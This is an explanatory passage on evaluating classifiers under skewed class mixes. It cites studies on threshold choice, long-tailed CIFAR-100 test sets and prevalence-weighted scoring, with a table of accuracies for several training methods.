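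The choice of summary metric can affect how a developer configures a model, as well as which model ranks first. Balla and colleagues tried two rules for discarding topics predicted with low confidence. A single cutoff for all topics gave an F1 score of 60.8%, but the model never predicted 15.1% of the topics. Separate cutoffs for each topic lowered the F1 score to 58.1% and the share of never-predicted topics to 6.9%. Their F1 score pools all the labels, so common topics dominate it, and a developer who used it alone would choose the single cutoff, which misses more of the tail.

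When nobody knows what mix of cases a model will meet, evaluators can test it under several. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Long-tailed Image Classification*, trained models on a skewed version of CIFAR-100 and drew a series of test sets from its 100 categories, numbered from most to least frequent in training. In each test set,

share of category c ∝ 100^(−|c − a| / 99)

where a is the position of the most common category. With a = 1 the test is skewed in the same way as the training data. As a rises, the peak moves towards the categories that were rare in training. The table gives accuracy for four of the 14 training methods they compared.

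| Training method | Highest | Lowest | Average over test sets | Balanced test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 60.7% | 14.4% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| RIDE, which combines several networks | 67.2% | 17.4% | 42.9% | 42.5% |
| LADE, which separates the training mix from the predictions | 63.7% | 39.4% | 49.5% | 43.6% |
| PCL, which learns a centre for each category | 62.7% | 37.0% | 50.9% | 50.5% |

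With ordinary training, accuracy ranges from 14% to 61% depending on the mix of test data. Of the 14 methods, RIDE has the highest peak accuracy, LADE the highest minimum and PCL the highest average.

The average over the test sets adds little information beyond accuracy on the balanced test set, because moving the peak across all the categories gives each a similar weight overall. For 13 of the 14 methods, the two figures differ by at most 0.6 points. LADE is the exception, perhaps because its predictions can be adjusted to the expected mix of categories. The highest and lowest scores are more informative, since they show how much a change in that mix could raise or lower accuracy in use.

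The mixes in the most extreme test sets may never occur in practice, though. Flores and colleagues instead propose averaging a cost-weighted score over a limited range of plausible mixes. If a hospital expects between 1% and 5% of patients to have a disease, a model's performance at 50% doesn't matter. They also let the decision rule change with the mix, as a hospital could. Testing a model with a fixed rule may understate how well it could perform, since adjusting for the new mix can recover some of the lost accuracy, as it did for the image classifiers with skewed priors.

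If an evaluator publishes the score and number of test cases for each bucket, readers can recompute the total without running the model again, using their own figures for how common each bucket is and how serious its errors are. The result is reliable only if the cases within each bucket resemble those the readers will meet. A hospital that sees mostly untreated collapsed lungs would get the wrong answer from a bucket in which 80% of the patients already had a drain.
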